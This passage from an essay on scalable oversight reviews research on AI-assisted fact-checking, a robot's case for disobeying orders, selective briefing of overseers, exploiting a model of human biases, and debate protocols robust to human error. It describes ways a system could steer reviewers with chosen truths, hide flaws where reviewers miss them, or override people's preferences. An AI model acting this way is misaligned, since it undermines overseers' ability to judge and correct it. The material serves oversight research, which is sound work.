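Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants did better when they exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This improves scores, but it doesn't protect people from the chatbot's mistakes on questions where only the chatbot has any expertise.

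These results come from old models and simple forms of help, and Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about more sophisticated methods. They still show that giving an overseer access to the facts doesn't guarantee an informed verdict.

### Evidence without a recommendation

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Google DeepMind on checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's chatbot. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time.

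The researchers therefore focused on helping people with those 280 sentences. They divided raters into ten groups, with one working unaided and the others seeing different parts of the fact-checker's work. The only help that significantly improved overall accuracy was showing raters the search results and quotations from web pages, without any reasoning or conclusion. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's conclusion was right, and did not lower accuracy where that conclusion was wrong.

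Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and conclusions did even better when it was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the project, Bridgers (2024) said that some ways of presenting the same information are more "leading" than others.

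When raters who saw the quotations handled the uncertain sentences and the AI handled the rest, accuracy over all the sentences rose to 91.3%, better than either achieved alone. But as raters gained practice, the quotations stopped making a significant difference, and seeing the AI's conclusions and confidence made raters less accurate than working unaided. A developer would therefore have to keep testing which kinds of help still work.

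These experiments measured accuracy about facts. Jain and colleagues argue that on questions of preference, people are more accurate than AI systems by definition. That claim is too strong for predictions about what will satisfy someone, which people often get wrong, but it is a good reason for an assistant to present the evidence and leave the verdict to the overseer.

### Steering a verdict with true facts

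Whoever chooses which facts to show an overseer can change the verdict without saying anything false. Suppose a reviewer approves 50 programs out of 100. Ten of the approvals and ten of the rejections are due to factual mistakes, so a fully informed reviewer would still approve 50. If the system shows the reviewer the relevant facts only for the mistaken rejections, the reviewer approves 60. Each new verdict is better informed than the one it replaced, but the overall result favours the system by ten approvals.

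A system trained on the second verdict has an incentive to do this. Training rewards whichever briefing wins approval, so informing the overseer moves the original problem from the program to the briefing about it. People do the same when they have a side to argue. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments by Michael and colleagues in which a person argued for one answer in front of a judge who knew less. The judges made many of their errors because the person arguing had obscured the relevant evidence.

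Leaving out the drawbacks made little difference in the light bulb experiment, but about 70% of American consumers already had a CFL at home, so many participants knew the drawbacks from experience. A reviewer looking at an unfamiliar program lacks that experience, so leaving out its drawbacks could mislead them.

A developer can stop the system from choosing which facts reviewers see. For example, the developer could give every reviewer the full results of the same security scan, whatever their first verdict was. The developer could also reward a second system for pointing out what the first one left out, or let reviewers ask their own questions. None of these fully solves the problem. Reviewers may not read a long report, and asking questions only helps if they know what to ask. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant and how to word them, and two accurate descriptions can lead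 to different verdicts, as the example of survival and mortality rates showed.

### When disobedience serves the person better

Silent correction avoids these problems of presentation, and it is the only practical choice when a system makes thousands of decisions that nobody has time to review twice. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when it benefits the person. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step and the robot may disobey. They define two quantities:

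- *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- *Autonomy advantage* is how much better the robot's action is for the person, on average, than the action they ordered.

The robot estimates the person's preferences from all their orders so far, then does what is best under that estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best such robot never has a negative autonomy advantage, and it always obeys only if the person always gives the best order. For example, someone who orders regular coffee on 19 mornings and decaf on the 20th may have pressed the wrong button. A robot that has learned the person's tastes can ignore some of these slips, while an obedient robot acts on all of them. The more often the person slips, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

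A wrong model can turn the gain into a loss. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the robot thinks a person's taste in coffee depends only on size, with either bigger or smaller cups always better. A medium is then never the single best choice, so when the person orders one, the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings a small or a large. In simulations where the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person, the autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with an obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

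Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. If the model is rich enough, some set of preferences nearly always explains any single order, so a robot that picks the best-fitting preferences after one order should almost always agree with that order. The robot can obey its first ten orders while checking how often it disagrees, and keep obeying if it disagrees too often. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

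The simulated people made only random slips. If a reviewer always misses the same kind of vulnerability, a robot that expects random slips will conclude that the reviewer likes that kind. The theorem applies to this reviewer only if the robot's model includes the reviewer's false belief. The check on early orders may not reveal the problem, because a preference for such vulnerabilities would also explain the orders.

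A better check is to inform a random sample of overseers and compare their new verdicts with the system's predictions. The developer could then correct verdicts silently only where the predictions have been accurate. However, a system could correctly predict that 77% of informed shoppers will choose the CFL light bulb without being able to predict which shoppers will.

### Helping people or overriding them

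Armstrong and Mindermann point out a "darker side" to the case for disobedience. If a robot can serve an irrational person's preferences better by ignoring their orders, it might serve those preferences better still by taking control away from the person.

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann try to define the difference between help and manipulation. They say that a system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour has high regret (falls far short of the best possible) under that function. Both manipulative and informative advertisements can change what someone buys, but one that manipulates them into buying a useless gadget overrides their reward function, while one that truthfully tells them about a better light bulb does not. The definition also covers drugs, propaganda and coercion.

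To apply the definition, an observer already has to know what the person wants. Otherwise, the gadget purchase could also be explained by the advertisement giving the buyer a new preference, which the gadget satisfied. The definition also has no natural baseline. A system that leaves someone less than perfectly rational counts as overriding their preferences too, so turning them into a perfect pursuer of their own goals, by any means, would count as an improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics leaves out "mental integrity" and "self-determination". A person who values making their own decisions has a reason to prefer being informed, even if a silent correction would lead to the same verdict.

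Even a system that is nearly certain what someone wants may gain by changing that person's preferences. Suppose a person's life is worth 10 by their present preferences, and the system could give them new preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Their life would then be worth 9.9 by the old preferences and 100 by the new ones. If the system assigns a 1% probability to the new preferences being the ones that count, the change is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 10.8 on average, which is more than 10. The same can happen whenever a system averages over different accounts of someone's preferences, because an unlikely account can determine the result if the system could achieve enough under it.

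### The danger of knowing where people go wrong

Silent correction requires a detailed model of people's mistakes, and a system with the wrong goal could use the same model against them. In Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, the example is a program that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that relate to what the user enjoys, such as genre, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that they finish the video is

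exp(−(distance from their preferences)² − (distance from their weaknesses)²).

A video that matches the user well on either set of features therefore keeps them watching, but only a match on the first set benefits them. In the model, a video's value to the user is 10 − 100 × (distance from their preferences)², where zero is the value of doing something else.

In a simulation of 150 users, a program that knew the users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, and left them worse off by 2.4 a day than if they had done something else. A program with the same knowledge that recommended the video they would enjoy most got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3.

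Programs that aimed to keep people watching also left users worse off when they initially knew only users' preferences or only their weaknesses. The program that knew only the preferences did the least harm at first, because it had to offer users something they liked. The other kept people watching just as well, but it began by exploiting their weaknesses. Both moved towards the −2.4 result as they learned the rest from users' behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and work out their values from those.

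The sizes of these losses depend on a formula the researchers chose. The harm comes from the program's goal, since the helpful program knew just as much, but a system in training doesn't yet have the right goal. A belief model of a code reviewer is in effect a list of the flaws they overlook, and a system rewarded for approval could use it to decide where to leave flaws. A developer could reduce this risk by using the belief model only to calculate rewards and denying the system direct access to it, although the system might still learn much of the same information from its rewards.

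### Staying safe without finding the mistakes

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed a third option, which is to design oversight that stays safe when some human answers are systematically wrong, without working out which ones. The proposal builds on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about whether a claim is true and a human judges.

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of some collection of questions. In the debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may pick any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the collection and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. Alice can then win only if her argument survives every such set of errors.

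Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's case that a program is safe depends on a reviewer's answer about a single line of code, Bob replaces that answer and wins. If she has 30 separate supporting answers and any 16 of them would be enough, Bob can replace only ten, which leaves 20, and she wins without anyone having to know which of the reviewer's answers were wrong.

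A list of every question on which Bob would replace the answer could be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. This keeps Bob consistent, and the developer can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it stays within its limit.

One of the proposal's unsolved problems is which questions to use when measuring a reviewer's errors. A reviewer might be right about 99% of everyday questions about code, but a debate could lead to strange questions that all fall within the other 1%. The developer could measure errors on the questions that debates produce, but would then have to assume that people are mostly right about those.

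Setting ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal was to have teams of experts spend longer on some questions and see how often their answers differ from the usual ones. Another was to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly, but this bases the setting on usefulness rather than safety.

A commenter made the more basic objection that for many questions, only a tiny share of all possible human answers is relevant, so Bob could replace all of those and Alice would lose even when she was right. This seems especially likely for preferences. When the question is whether a reviewer minds a vulnerability in a prototype, the only relevant answer may be the reviewer's own. If Bob can replace it, their sincere preference has no effect on the outcome.

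Later work has advanced the theory but still relies on assumptions about people. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates were, for example, 10% and 5%, a false claim would pass one check at most 15% of the time and three checks in a row about 0.3% of the time. But the three-check figure holds only if the rates stay that low at every check, and a person who misunderstands the first check may misunderstand the others in the same way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate procedure with worst-case guarantees and proves that improving on it requires further assumptions about the structure of human judgements.

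*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute as Irving's proposal, explains why such assumptions are hard to justify for research done by AI. Existing methods assume that a person can judge each small part of a task correctly, but experts will still disagree about some parts. Training on human approval also concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Separate pieces of evidence may also share a hidden flaw. If Alice's 30 supporting answers all rely on one mistaken idea about how the program works, they can all be wrong together, and an ε based on how often people err on ordinary questions may be far too small.
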